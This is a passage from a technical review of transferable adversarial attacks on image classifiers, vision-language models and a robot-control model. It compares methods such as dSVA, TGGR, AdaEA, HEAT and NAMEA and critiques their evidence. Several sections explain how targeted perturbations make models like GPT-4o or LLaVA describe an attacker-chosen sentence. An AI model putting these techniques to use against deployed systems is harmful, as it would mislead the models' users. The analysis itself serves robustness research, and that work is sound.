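| ConvNeXt with convolutional stem | 12.8 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 and Swin-L combined | 11.7 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| Mean | 19.1 | 13.8 | 18.2 |

DINO alone did better on five of the eight, but the differences are small. On 1,000 images, a rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so the results don't establish that adding MAE does harm. However, the 13-point gain seen on ordinary models did not appear here, even though the attack had a 60% larger budget.

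Wu and colleagues say that structural features matter more to robust models because those models have smooth decision boundaries, but they did not test this. Repeating the λ sweep on the eight defended models would test it more directly. If DINO's features matter most there, the best λ should move towards 1. It would also help to measure whether the DINO generator changes shapes more than textures, since the paper supports this only with feature visualisations.

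A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve shape, is that joint training uses part of a fixed pixel budget on a surrogate that has little in common with the target. MAE's perturbations transferred poorly to both groups of defended models, trailing DINO's by 17 points in the first and 5 in the second, yet a joint generator with λ = 0.5 still gives MAE half the weight. This can't be the full explanation, because adding MAE raised the average by 10 points on the first six defended models, even though it was much the weaker surrogate there.

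### Other kinds of image

Wu and colleagues trained the generators on ImageNet and also tested them on classifiers for other datasets. In these tests they varied the attention weighting and the stride, which is the distance between neighbouring patches. At the usual stride of 16 pixels the patches lie side by side, while at a stride of 8 they overlap and the network processes several times as many.

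Nine of these targets were classifiers for bird species, car models and aircraft types, three for each. Averaging over all nine gives:

| Stride | Attention weighting | DINO only | MAE only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 57.4 | 39.7 | 70.2 |
| 16 | Yes | 51.8 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| 8 | No | 61.9 | 39.8 | 57.5 |
| 8 | Yes | 39.3 | 43.1 | 68.0 |

The gain from adding a second surrogate depends heavily on these settings. With overlapping patches, the joint version was 25 points ahead of the better single version when attention weighting was used, but 4 points behind DINO alone without it. In the unweighted setting, DINO beat the joint version on eight of the nine targets. The paper's text mentions only one case in which DINO did better, a car classifier, but DINO is ahead on three targets even when each version uses its best settings for each target.

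The joint averages also vary less across settings than the single ones. Three of the four lie between 68% and 70%, whereas DINO's range from 39% to 62%. Using two surrogates may therefore help an attacker who can't test on the target, because a bad choice of settings matters less. Attention weighting, for example, helped MAE at both strides but hurt DINO at both, so it isn't the general improvement that the ImageNet ablation suggested.

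On four datasets with coarser categories, the joint version did best in 9 of 16 comparisons with matched settings. One of the four is SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At a stride of 16, DINO alone beat the joint version there, by 12.9% to 8.9% without attention weighting and by 9.3% to 8.8% with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that DINO's sensitivity to overall shape suits digit recognition. But at a stride of 8, the joint version beat DINO in both settings, by 8.8% to 6.5% and by 11.7% to 7.5%. Sensitivity to shape can't by itself explain this reversal, since neither the digits nor DINO's contrastive training changed. With rates this low, chance differences between training runs may be enough to explain it.

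### What would isolate the second paradigm?

The ImageNet results are good evidence that, for this generator and this feature loss, attacking DINO and MAE together transfers better to ordinary models than attacking either alone. They don't show whether the improvement requires sources from different paradigms or joint optimisation against them.

The paper doesn't test two surrogates of the same paradigm, such as DINO and MoCo v3, which are both contrastive. If that pair also reached about 79%, the benefit would come from having a second network, and masked-image training would have no special role. Attacking two sets of features in a single network, such as DINO's keys and queries, would show whether a second network is necessary. If a single network trained on both contrastive and masked-image objectives matched the joint version, the combination of paradigms would matter more than the number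 of surrogates.

The joint generator also made about 45% more weight updates than the single-feature generators, which could have been trained longer to match. The extra updates are unlikely to explain its whole advantage. At a stride of 8, the joint generator made twice as many updates as the single-feature ones (with batches of 6 instead of 12), yet it still lost to DINO without attention weighting.

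Wu and colleagues did not compare joint with independent optimisation. They already had a DINO-only and an MAE-only generator, so with no further training they could have added the two perturbations for each image, clipped the result to the budget and measured its fooling rate. The total training times would have been similar, at about eight hours for the two single generators and seven for the joint one. Without that result, the joint generator's 79.5% can't be credited to joint optimisation, because the merged perturbations might have scored 70% or 80%.

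Results for individual images would also help, because the published rates don't show whether the DINO and MAE versions fool the same images. Averaged over the twelve targets, at least one of the two would succeed on 84.5% of images if their failures were independent, and on 69.9% if one version's successes always included the other's. The joint version's 79.5%, achieved with one perturbation per image, falls between these values. This result would be more impressive if the overlap were large, since the joint version would then be fooling many images that neither single version could.

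The paper also doesn't report the cosine between the two losses' gradients, on the pixels or on the generator's weights. Wu and colleagues call the two kinds of feature complementary because combining them improves transfer, which is a reasonable use of the word but doesn't explain the improvement. The gradients might be nearly perpendicular, or they might conflict mildly and still share useful components with the targets' gradients. They might also be fairly similar, with the second surrogate mainly averaging out quirks of the first.

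### An outside test

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests seven generator attacks, including dSVA, at ε = 16 on thirteen models and defences. dSVA came third, averaging 58.5%. LTP, a 2021 attack that separates the intermediate features of original and altered images, averaged 75.1%, and CDTP, which appears to be CDA under another name, averaged 69.6%. LTP and CDTP may have had an advantage on ResNet-50, the benchmark's default surrogate, but leaving that model out doesn't change the order.

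The average combines very different results. dSVA had the highest rate of the seven on the supervised ViT (56.3%) and against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model (46.9%). It had the lowest rate against NRP, a defence that uses a trained network to remove perturbations (15.3%, compared with LTP's 69.8%). NRP alone accounts for about four of the roughly sixteen points by which dSVA's average trails LTP's.

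dSVA also did worse in the benchmark than in the original paper, despite the larger budget. Six of the targets appear in both under the same names, though not necessarily in the same size or with the same weights. On these six, dSVA averaged 76.7% in the paper with ε = 10 and 67.2% in the benchmark with ε = 16. The largest drops were on Visformer (81.4% to 66.1%), PiT (50.5% to 36.5%) and ResNet-50 (81.7% to 68.0%). Different versions of the targets could account for some of this, and so could differences in the generator or in how each team prepared the images. In late March 2026, the readme of Wu, Tan and colleagues' code repository, *dSVA* (2025), still carried a notice that the repository would "soon be updated".

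Wang and colleagues list dSVA as an attack that benefits from combining global and local features. Their benchmark measures how well dSVA transfers, but it has no DINO-only or MAE-only version, so it can't show whether the combination is the reason. The evidence on that question is still the dSVA team's own comparison of three generators.

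## What happens when image and text targets are combined?

*Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measures the angle between the gradients of two feature types that differ in modality, which the dSVA experiments did not measure. Its targeted attack, TGGR, is designed for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. The attacker picks a sentence and alters the image so that the model describes it in roughly those words.

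### Two ways to aim at a sentence

The surrogates are CLIP models, whose image encoder $E_I$ and text encoder $E_T$ share one space. An attacker who wants the sentence s can raise either of two similarities:

$$S_T(x') = \cos\left(E_I(x'),\,E_T(s)\right), \qquad S_I(x') = \cos\left(E_I(x'),\,E_I(G(s))\right)$$

The first compares the altered image with the sentence. The second compares the altered image with a picture that a text-to-image generator G, here Stable Diffusion, produces from the sentence.

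The sentence states exactly what the attacker wants, but Zhao and co-workers found in 2023 that aiming at a generated picture transfers better. The picture has a drawback too, because it contains things the sentence never mentioned. Given "a photo of a dog", the generator has to choose a breed and a background, and the attack then pulls the image towards those as well. Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two gradients, $g_I$ from the picture and $g_T$ from the sentence, in a weighted sum:

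$$g = \alpha\, g_I + (1-\alpha)\, g_T$$

They used three CLIP surrogates, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 signed steps of 1/255. To choose α, they had BLIP-2, an open vision-language model, caption the altered images, and compared the captions with the target sentences. The captions were closest to the targets at α = 0.7. Results were worse below 0.3, where the text dominates, and above 0.9, where the picture does. BLIP-2 is also one of the models in the final test, so the choice of α has the same weakness as the choice of λ in dSVA.

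### How often the gradients conflict

With α fixed at 0.7, they recorded the cosine between $g_I$ and $g_T$ for 200 images at three points in the attack:

| Step | Images with a negative cosine | Share | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 15.5% | 0.267 |
| 150 | 153 | 76.5% | −0.148 |
| 299 | 167 | 83.5% | −0.204 |

These cosines are far larger in magnitude than those between random directions or between the gradients of the five ImageNet classifiers discussed earlier. The comparison with the classifiers isn't quite fair, because $g_I$ and $g_T$ pass through the same image encoders and differ only in their target directions in the shared space.

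Measurements at a single step may also be noisy. TGGR builds on M-Attack, an image-target attack that uses a random crop of the altered image at every step. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that M-Attack's gradients from successive crops are dissimilar, even where the crops overlap. But noise that hides the sign of the cosine would pull the share of conflicts towards 50%, so it can't explain a rise from 15.5% to 83.5%.

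### One-sided projection

TGGR changes the image gradient only when it conflicts with the text gradient. In that case it removes the part of $g_I$ that lies along $g_T$:

$$g_I^{refined} = g_I - \frac{g_I\cdot g_T}{\|g_T\|^2}\,g_T \qquad \text{if } g_I\cdot g_T < 0$$

The remaining image gradient, $g_I^{refined}$, is perpendicular to the text gradient. The attack then forms the weighted sum as before, with $g_I^{refined}$ in place of $g_I$. Huang and colleagues took the idea from PCGrad, a method for training one network on several tasks. PCGrad adjusts both gradients, but they leave the text gradient unchanged because the attacker's goal is a sentence.

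Suppose the text gradient is (1, 0), the image gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) and α is 0.7. The plain mixture is

$$0.7\,(-0.6,\ 0.8) + 0.3\,(1,\ 0) = (-0.12,\ 0.56)$$

so a small step along it makes the image less similar to the sentence. Projection reduces the image gradient to (0, 0.8), and the refined mixture is (0.30, 0.56). To first order, progress on each objective is the dot product of the mixture with that objective's original gradient. The table gives it for this example and for two unit gradients at the average cosine measured at step 299.

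| Cosine | Mixture | Progress on text | Progress on image |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | Plain | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| −0.6 | Refined | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| −0.204 | Plain | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| −0.204 | Refined | 0.30 | 0.61 |

In the strong conflict, projection makes the update improve the text objective instead of harming it, but roughly halves progress on the image objective. At the average cosine, projection reduces image progress very little, and the plain mixture was already improving the text objective, only more slowly. For gradients of equal length and α = 0.7, the plain mixture harms the text objective only when the cosine is below −0.43. So most of the negative cosines behind the 83.5% may have slowed progress on the text objective without reversing it, though Huang and colleagues don't report how many fell below that level or how long the two gradients were.

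There is another way to write the same operation. For gradients of length 1 with a negative cosine c, the refined mixture equals

$$\alpha\, g_I + \left(1-\alpha+\alpha|c|\right) g_T$$

The image gradient is back in its original form, and the text gradient has a larger weight. In the worked example, that weight rises from 0.30 to 0.72. At a cosine of −0.204, it rises to 0.44. This is equivalent to a plain mixture with α of about 0.61, because a signed step ignores the gradient's overall length. Projection therefore gives the text more weight as conflict grows. A useful control would be a plain mixture whose α falls from 0.7 to about 0.6 over the run.

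The paper's guarantee that each step improves the text objective, or at least does not lower it, holds only for steps along the refined gradient itself. TGGR takes signed steps, which can still lower the text objective, as in the earlier example with one very large pixel gradient.

### How much comes from the text, and how much from projection?

Huang and colleagues tested TGGR on two open models and counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the target's answer at least slightly similar to the chosen sentence (a score above 0.3). M-Attack, which uses only the generated picture, succeeded 80% of the time on BLIP-2 and 84% on LLaVA-13B, while TGGR succeeded 82% and 90% of the time. TGGR also scored 3.3 and 4.5 points higher on a separate measure of similarity, computed with CLIP's text encoders on a scale of 0 to 100.

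The gains in success rate are small for the number of images. Every success rate in the paper is an even whole number. With 200 test images, the rates could have varied in steps of half a point, so this suggests they come from 50 images. If so, TGGR beat M-Attack by one image on BLIP-2 and three on LLaVA. The similarity scores are better evidence because they measure how close each answer is to the target, not just whether it passes a threshold, and they rose for every text encoder on both models.

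Neither open-model comparison separates the effect of the text target from that of projection. The only breakdown is for GPT-4o, a closed commercial model. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with the image target alone, 74% with the text target alone, 92% with both, and 96% with both plus projection. Adding the text target thus accounts for 10 of the 14 points gained over the image target alone, and projection for the other 4. If the test used 50 images, those gains are five images and two. By similarity score the gains are nearly equal, at 2.3 points for the text target and 2.1 for projection. The evidence for adding a text target is stronger than the evidence for projection, but the success rates probably understate projection's effect.

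No independent test seems to have settled the question. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) compares seven targeted attacks, including M-Attack, on six open models, but it does not include TGGR.

A larger study does compare text, image and fused targets on open models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, used 1,000 pairs of images and target sentences, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The table gives targeted success rates on five of their models:

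| Target model | Sentence only | Picture only | Fused (Chain of Attack) | SGHA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 48.2 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 89.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 94.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 73.7 | 84.0 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.0 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 95.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 4.1 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 73.4 |

The image target outperformed the text target on every model, by 9 to 24 points. But combining the two outperformed the image target alone only on UniDiffuser, and only by about a point. This is weaker support for combining modalities than the TGGR results provide.

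The fused attack isn't the same as TGGR's plain mixture, although the two are related. *Chain of Attack* (2024) combines image and text embeddings into one target before computing a gradient. If the altered image's embedding z has length 1, and u and t are the embeddings of the picture and the sentence, then

$$z\cdot\left(\alpha u+(1-\alpha)t\right) = \alpha\, z\cdot u+(1-\alpha)\, z\cdot t$$

Moving towards a fused target is therefore the same as following a weighted sum of the image and text gradients. An experimenter sees only the combined gradient, which hides any conflict between the two targets but does not remove it. Chain of Attack also generates a new caption for the altered image at every step and pushes the image away from its original content. That push may explain why it produced wrong descriptions of any kind more often than the image-only attack (60.3% against 49.9% on LLaVA-NeXT)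 but did not produce the chosen description more often.

SGHA-Attack had by far the best results, and it adds its text and image losses without removing conflicts between them. This shows that a plain sum can work very well, but not that projection is unnecessary, because SGHA-Attack also uses five generated pictures instead of one and matches features from several layers. Settings matter at least as much as the choice of target here. M-Attack succeeded on BLIP-2 80% of the time in the TGGR paper and 9.9% of the time in the SGHA-Attack paper, which used half the budget, a third of the steps and a different measure of success.

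### Harmful detail, or a trade-off?

Huang and colleagues interpret the conflicts as evidence that irrelevant visual detail harms the attack. They suggest that both gradients push towards the general subject of the sentence early in the attack. Later, the image gradient pushes towards textures and other fine details of the generated picture, which conflict with the sentence. They show two cases in which M-Attack failed. In one, the sentence was about a luggage cart, but the model described a sailboat and a faint cityscape. With TGGR's version, the model described a luggage cart.

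The alternative is that the cosine turned negative because the attack was working. Gradients cancel at an optimum, as explained earlier, and with CLIP embeddings the conflict can appear well before the attack gets there. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine between the direction that brings z closer to u and the direction that brings it closer to t is

$$c = \frac{u\cdot t-(z\cdot u)(z\cdot t)}{\sqrt{\left(1-(z\cdot u)^2\right)\left(1-(z\cdot t)^2\right)}}$$

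The directions conflict once the product of the two similarities achieved so far exceeds the similarity between the picture and the sentence. Suppose, as an invented example, that the picture and the sentence have a similarity of 0.3. If the original image has a similarity of 0.5 to the picture and 0.15 to the sentence, the cosine between the two directions is 0.26. If the attack raises these similarities to 0.85 and 0.45, the cosine falls to −0.18. This is almost exactly how the cosine moved in the experiment, and here it happens with the same picture and while both objectives improve a great deal. Pixel gradients also depend on the image encoder, which can change the angles, so this example illustrates the mechanism and is not a prediction.

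The timing fits this account, because most of the fall in the cosine had happened by step 150. That is late in the attack, since a pixel can reach the budget limit in 16 steps. The image objective depends only on the similarity of two CLIP embeddings and has no term for realism or texture, so a late shift towards fine detail is possible but needs separate evidence.

Besides stray detail, u and t also differ because of the *modality gap*. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space, so even a picture that showed only what the sentence describes would lie some distance from it. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), a constant offset between the average image and the average text explains most of the gap. Some of the conflict could therefore arise whatever the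 generated picture shows.

The cause of the gap is still disputed. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several explanations, including random initialisation, the contrastive loss itself, mismatched pairs and too little training. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) links the gap to an information imbalance, since images contain details that their captions leave out. This partly supports Huang and colleagues' idea of extraneous visual detail. But the imbalance would be a general property of how CLIP relates photographs to captions, and a better text-to-image generator wouldn't remove it.

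The transfer results are also evidence against treating the text gradient as the correct direction. In both papers the image target alone beat the text target alone, even though success was measured by similarity to the text, and the best mixture gave the image 70% of the weight. Much of the image gradient therefore helps to produce the right words on a model the attacker can't see. A component that opposes the text gradient on the surrogate might still help on the target model.

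The trade-off account doesn't explain everything, because 31 of the 200 images already showed a conflict at step 1, before the attack had time to converge. Noise from the crops or stray detail could have caused some of these conflicts. The improvement from projection doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, because giving more weight to the text late in the run could help under either.

Plotting the similarity to each target alongside the cosine between the gradients would show whether the text objective was still improving when the gradients came into conflict. Another test would replace the single picture with the average of several pictures of the same sentence, as SGHA-Attack does. Details that vary between pictures, such as breed and background, would partly cancel, so conflict should fall sharply if they cause it. A third test would run the attack with two paraphrases of one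 sentence and no picture, since any conflict between those gradients near the end couldn't come from visual detail.

### Individual and common features

I&CA, the "Individual & Common feature Attack" by Qian, Kong and Bao (2026), is based on a nearly opposite diagnosis. It is an untargeted attack on models that match images with text, as in finding the right caption for a photograph. Qian and colleagues distinguish individual features, which belong to one modality, from common features, which appear when image and text interact in the model. They argue that earlier attacks used one modality's individual features to guide perturbations of the other, so the perturbations overfitted to what the model had learned about the guiding modality.

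I&CA first drives the individual features apart within each modality, then suppresses the common features to disrupt how the model combines image and text. It also randomly alters both inputs, which is meant to stop the perturbation from overfitting to either. Across several models and tasks, Qian and colleagues report an average improvement in transfer of 6.15% over DRA, a 2024 attack that diversifies the images used during optimisation.

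TGGR corrects the image gradient to suit a particular text, which is the kind of guidance I&CA is meant to avoid. The two approaches can be reconciled because their goals differ. TGGR is meant to make the target model produce one specific sentence, so the text takes priority. I&CA succeeds if the model makes any wrong match, so neither modality needs to take priority.

The 6.15% is a result for the whole design, so it doesn't show how much comes from separating the two kinds of feature and how much from the random alterations. A fair test would keep the alterations and attack the individual features alone, the common features alone, and both together. If an attack changes both image and text, the test should also report the effect of each change separately, because they can transfer very differently. One experiment in *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) used ALBEF as the surrogate model and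 a related model, TCL, as the target. When the task was to find text for an image, changing only the caption succeeded 9.4% of the time, and changing only the image succeeded 4.6% of the time.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes an attack that optimises a second, reference perturbation and uses its gradient to correct the main one for quirks of the surrogate. This addresses transfer more directly than TGGR's criterion does, because a direction can agree perfectly with the text and still work only on the surrogate. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, perturb both image and text and add a loss term that aligns the gradients of the two perturbations. That should reduce conflict, but if the gradients became almost parallel, the second would be redundant.

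## Does removing gradient conflicts improve transfer?

TGGR's projection changes only the image gradient, because the attacker's goal is a sentence. An attacker who combines DINO with MAE, or several classifiers, has no reason to favour one gradient and needs a rule that treats them all alike. Researchers have tried projecting the gradients, reweighting them, deleting the pixels on which they disagree, and replacing the gradients with a common direction. Any of these methods can speed up an attack on its surrogates without improving transfer, so experimenters have to measure speed and transfer separately.

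### Symmetric projection

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, the multi-task training method that TGGR adapts. In an attack on several losses, it would work as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each loss separately.
2. Take one gradient and compare it with the others in random order. Whenever its cosine with another gradient is negative, remove the part that lies along that other gradient, using the same formula as TGGR.
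3. Do the same for every other gradient, add up the results and take a step along the sum.

PCGrad discards only the part of each gradient that opposes another. It needs no extra passes through the surrogates, just some dot products.

With two gradients, the result is again a weighted sum of the originals. If their lengths are a and b and their cosine c is negative, PCGrad steps along

$$\left(1+|c|\frac{b}{a}\right)g_1 + \left(1+|c|\frac{a}{b}\right)g_2$$

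When two gradients have equal lengths, symmetric projection weights them equally and gives the same direction as the plain sum, so both methods take the same step after the sign function. Symmetric projection of two gradients therefore corrects for unequal length, and only when the gradients conflict. TGGR's one-sided version gives the text more weight even when the lengths are equal. With three or more gradients, projection can change the direction whatever their lengths.

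This agrees with the theory in the original paper. Yu and colleagues say that conflict does no harm on its own, and becomes a problem when one gradient is also much longer and the loss curves sharply. They prove that a PCGrad update does at least as well as a plain one on the total loss if the curvature and step size are large enough and

$$c \le -\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

If the two gradients have equal length, the right-hand side is −1, so they would have to be exactly opposite. If one is ten times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.2 is enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

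*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its success depends on the random order of the projections. This dependence suggests that removing the opposing part of a gradient is not always right.

### The minimum-norm direction

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, MGDA, does have an objective at each step. It looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

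$$\min_{w_k \ge 0,\ \sum w_k = 1} \left\| \sum_k w_k g_k \right\|^2$$

If the shortest weighted average of the gradients is not zero, a small step along it raises every loss. If it is zero, no direction raises them all, and MGDA stops, even if the sum of the losses could still rise. MGDA also has to solve a small optimisation problem with one unknown per loss. It gives long gradients very little weight, though it deletes nothing outright.

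The table compares the rules on two gradients with lengths 10 and 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.2. For a small step of fixed length, it gives the rise in each loss as a percentage of the largest possible rise.

| Rule | First loss (long gradient) | Second loss (short gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 99.5 | −10.2 |
| PCGrad | 95.6 | 9.6 |
| Both rescaled to length 1 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| MGDA | 9.6 | 95.6 |

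PCGrad stops the second loss from falling but still works mostly on the first, while MGDA works mostly on the second. If the two gradients had equal lengths, all four rules would give the same direction.

MGDA gives more weight to short gradients, which is a drawback when attacking classifiers because it may put most of the weight on a surrogate that is already fooled and too little on the others.

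### Reweighting and filtering: AdaEA

*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called AdaEA, which combines two fixes. The first gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients are better at misleading the other surrogates. For each surrogate, the attack takes a trial step along that surrogate's gradient and measures how much the resulting image misleads the others, compared with trial steps along their own gradients. This weighting relies on the assumption that transfer within the ensemble predicts transfer to models outside it.

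The second repair filters the combined gradient pixel by pixel. At each pixel, every surrogate's gradient is a vector of three values, one per colour channel. The filter averages the cosines between these vectors over all pairs of surrogates and sets the combined gradient to zero wherever the average is −0.3 or lower. Those pixels don't change in the current step but can change in a later one.

The share of pixels the filter removes depends heavily on the number of surrogates. The cosine between two random directions in three dimensions is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so with two unrelated surrogates the filter would remove 35% of pixels by chance. With four surrogates, as in the main experiments, the average cosine cannot fall below −1/3, so the filter removes only pixels where the four vectors almost cancel. If the directions are random, that is about 3.5% of pixels. Unless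 real gradients disagree much more than random ones, the weights probably have more effect than the filter.

AdaEA's average success rate on CIFAR-10 was more than 15 percentage points higher than that of SVRE, an earlier attack that reduces the variance between surrogates' gradients. This result is for both repairs used together.

### A consensus direction: HEAT

In *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe HEAT, which replaces the individual gradients with a common direction and then adds weights:

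1. Stack the surrogates' gradients as the rows of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions $v_i$, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures how far the gradients as a group extend along it.
2. Keep the leading directions until their singular values make up 70% of the total, and discard the rest.
3. Take a trial step along the sum of the kept directions, $\sum_i \sigma_i v_i$.
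4. Recompute every surrogate's gradient at the resulting image and combine these gradients using two sets of weights. The first resembles AdaEA's. The second depends on each surrogate's loss at the trial image and on the cosine between its gradient and the others.

A large singular value does not mean that the gradients agree. For two gradients of equal length, the two directions are their sum and their difference, as in the Gram matrix described earlier. When the gradients conflict, the difference has the larger singular value, but a step along it raises one loss and lowers the other. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, and the published formulas do not specify how to choose it. When two equally long gradients have a cosine between −0.69 and 0.69, HEAT keeps both directions, and their weighted sum is one of the original gradients or its opposite. The researchers' code presumably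 fixes the signs, since random signs would often make the trial step lower the losses.

The second set of weights has a similar problem. According to the text, a surrogate has more influence when its gradient agrees more with the others, but the formula divides by the average cosine, so greater agreement makes the factor smaller. A negative average can also leave a later logarithm undefined.

Despite these problems, HEAT did well in its tests. On ImageNet, its average success rate on eight unseen models was 44.1%, compared with 38.3% for AdaEA and 18.4% for plain averaging. Ma and colleagues also added its components one at a time on CIFAR-10. Their overall averages seem to cover the eight unseen models and the four surrogates. If so, the surrogates' own average follows by subtraction:

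| Version | Four surrogates (inferred) | Eight unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 42.1 | 13.0 |
| Consensus direction | 62.6 | 31.7 |
| With the first set of weights | 63.1 | 36.7 |
| With both sets | 64.6 | 40.3 |

The consensus direction improved results on the surrogates and the unseen models by similar amounts. Adding the weights then improved transfer to the unseen models by 8.6 points, but improved results on the surrogates by only 2.

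In the same comparison, plain averaging fooled the two convolutional surrogates about 61% of the time and the two transformers only 23%. Full HEAT fooled the convolutional surrogates about 55% of the time and the transformers about 74%. The convolutional networks seem to have dominated the plain average. Simply rescaling the gradients might also have fixed this, but HEAT's ablation has no version with rescaled gradients.

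Two other results limit the claim. AdaEA scored 32.3% on the same unseen models, so the consensus direction alone did no better. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, HEAT led the next-best attack by 10.7 points with the basic iterative method, but by only 2.6 points when all the attacks used momentum.

### Attended and unattended regions: NAMEA

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) proposed looking for gradients in different parts of the image. Convolutional networks and vision transformers tend to rely on different regions. When noise covered the regions most important to a small ResNet, the accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, but that of transformers fell by less than 10%. A region that one surrogate ignores may therefore matter to a target with the other architecture.

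Their attack, NAMEA, borrows the structure of *meta-learning*, in which each update combines a training step with a test step. With four surrogates, every outer step works as follows:

1. Starting from the current image, attack one randomly chosen surrogate after another for 16 small steps, and keep the last gradient.
2. Start again from the same image. Before each of another 16 steps, find the region the chosen surrogate attends to and fill it with random noise, so that the gradient has to come from the rest of the image. Keep the last gradient here too.
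3. Set the second gradient to zero inside the attended region, add it to the first and move the image along the sum.

Another module rescales the gradients inside the surrogates during the second stage. NAMEA never measures whether two gradients conflict. It discards the second gradient in the regions the surrogate attends to, so the two can't conflict there, but they can still conflict elsewhere because the first gradient covers the whole image.

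Zou and colleagues report average gains of 15.0 points over AdaEA and 9.6 over SMER, a 2024 attack that updates the image on one surrogate at a time and learns how to weight them. These figures match their results with momentum. The printed average for AdaEA on convolutional targets is inconsistent with the individual results, and correcting it reduces the gain over AdaEA to 13.3 points. The table shows success rates for three underlying attacks, with equal weight for nine transformers and eight convolutional networks, none of which were surrogates.

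| Underlying attack | Plain average | AdaEA | SMER | NAMEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 23.9 | 36.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 |
| With momentum | 42.8 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 60.9 |
| With momentum and random resizing | 56.8 | 59.3 | 75.3 | 80.6 |

NAMEA was best in every row, but its lead over SMER shrank from 13.2 points to 5.3 as the underlying attack improved. AdaEA's lead over plain averaging shrank from 12.2 points to 2.5. Momentum and random resizing also smooth out irregularities in individual gradients, so they may already provide much of AdaEA's benefit. SMER, which has no filter for disagreement, overtook AdaEA by 16 points in the last row.

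The ablations suggest that NAMEA's gain comes mainly from having two different gradients to merge. The average success rate fell by 9.2 points without the second gradient, 7.4 without the first, and 2 without the rescaling module. Replacing only the merging rule with a simple average or learned weights lowered it by about 2.7 points. Zou and colleagues attribute that difference to the mask, which they say reduces interference between regions, but they report no cosine similarities that would show this.

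Taking the second gradient from unattended regions worked better than taking it from attended regions or random patches. It also worked better than replacing the masking with random shuffling and rotation of image blocks, a control that keeps the number of altered copies the same.

Another experiment varied the three surrogates. With mixed architectures, NAMEA beat AdaEA on transformer targets by 7.7 or 10.4 points, depending on the mix. The lead was 4.2 points with all transformers and 2.1 with all convolutional networks. This supports the idea that NAMEA helps most when the surrogates have different architectures, although success rates with all convolutional networks were so low (13.4% for NAMEA) that they left little room for a large lead.

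NAMEA also requires a lot of computation. The table counts the main computations in one step with four surrogates. The times per image are for complete attacks, and Zou and colleagues measured them on a single graphics card.

| Method | Surrogate gradients | Extra forward passes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4 | 0 | 0.03 s |
| PCGrad or MGDA | 4 | 0 | not reported |
| AdaEA | 8 | 16 | 0.10 s |
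| HEAT | 8 | 16 | not reported |
| NAMEA | 32, plus 16 attention maps | 0 | 0.91 s |

AdaEA used 22.1 GB of memory, compared with 4.5 GB for plain averaging and 6.5 GB for NAMEA. SMER took 0.70 seconds per image, so comparing NAMEA with SMER is much fairer than comparing it with AdaEA, which had about a ninth of NAMEA's computing time.

### Projection before and after

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) tested PCGrad by running the same attack with and without it. Their target was a robot-control model that produces each action by removing noise in ten steps, and the attacker had full access to it. Each objective was to disturb one of those steps, so the objectives differed by time step within a single model, not by feature type.

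They measured cancellation with a *survival ratio*:

$$R = \frac{\left\|\sum_k g_k\right\|}{\sum_k \|g_k\|}$$

It equals 1 when all the gradients point the same way and 0 when they cancel completely.

| Objectives combined | R, plain sum | R, PCGrad | Success, plain sum (%) | Success, PCGrad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 92 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 77 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 14.9 | 30.9 |

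Projection improved the attack every time. But an attack on the first step alone already succeeded 99.8% of the time, so even at its best, projection only recovered the success rate lost by adding objectives.

The survival ratio is weaker evidence than the success rates that removing conflicts helps, because the ratio can rise without any improvement in the attack. For example, two conflicting gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.2 have a ratio of 0.63. Projection raises the ratio to 0.77 but leaves the direction of their sum unchanged.

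It is also uncertain how much the gradients conflicted. Tae and Lee measured a ratio of 0.45 before projection, while ten perpendicular gradients of equal length would have a ratio of 0.32. Their gradients may therefore have agreed slightly overall, even though those of the first and last steps had a cosine of about −0.35. A single long gradient could also have raised the ratio.

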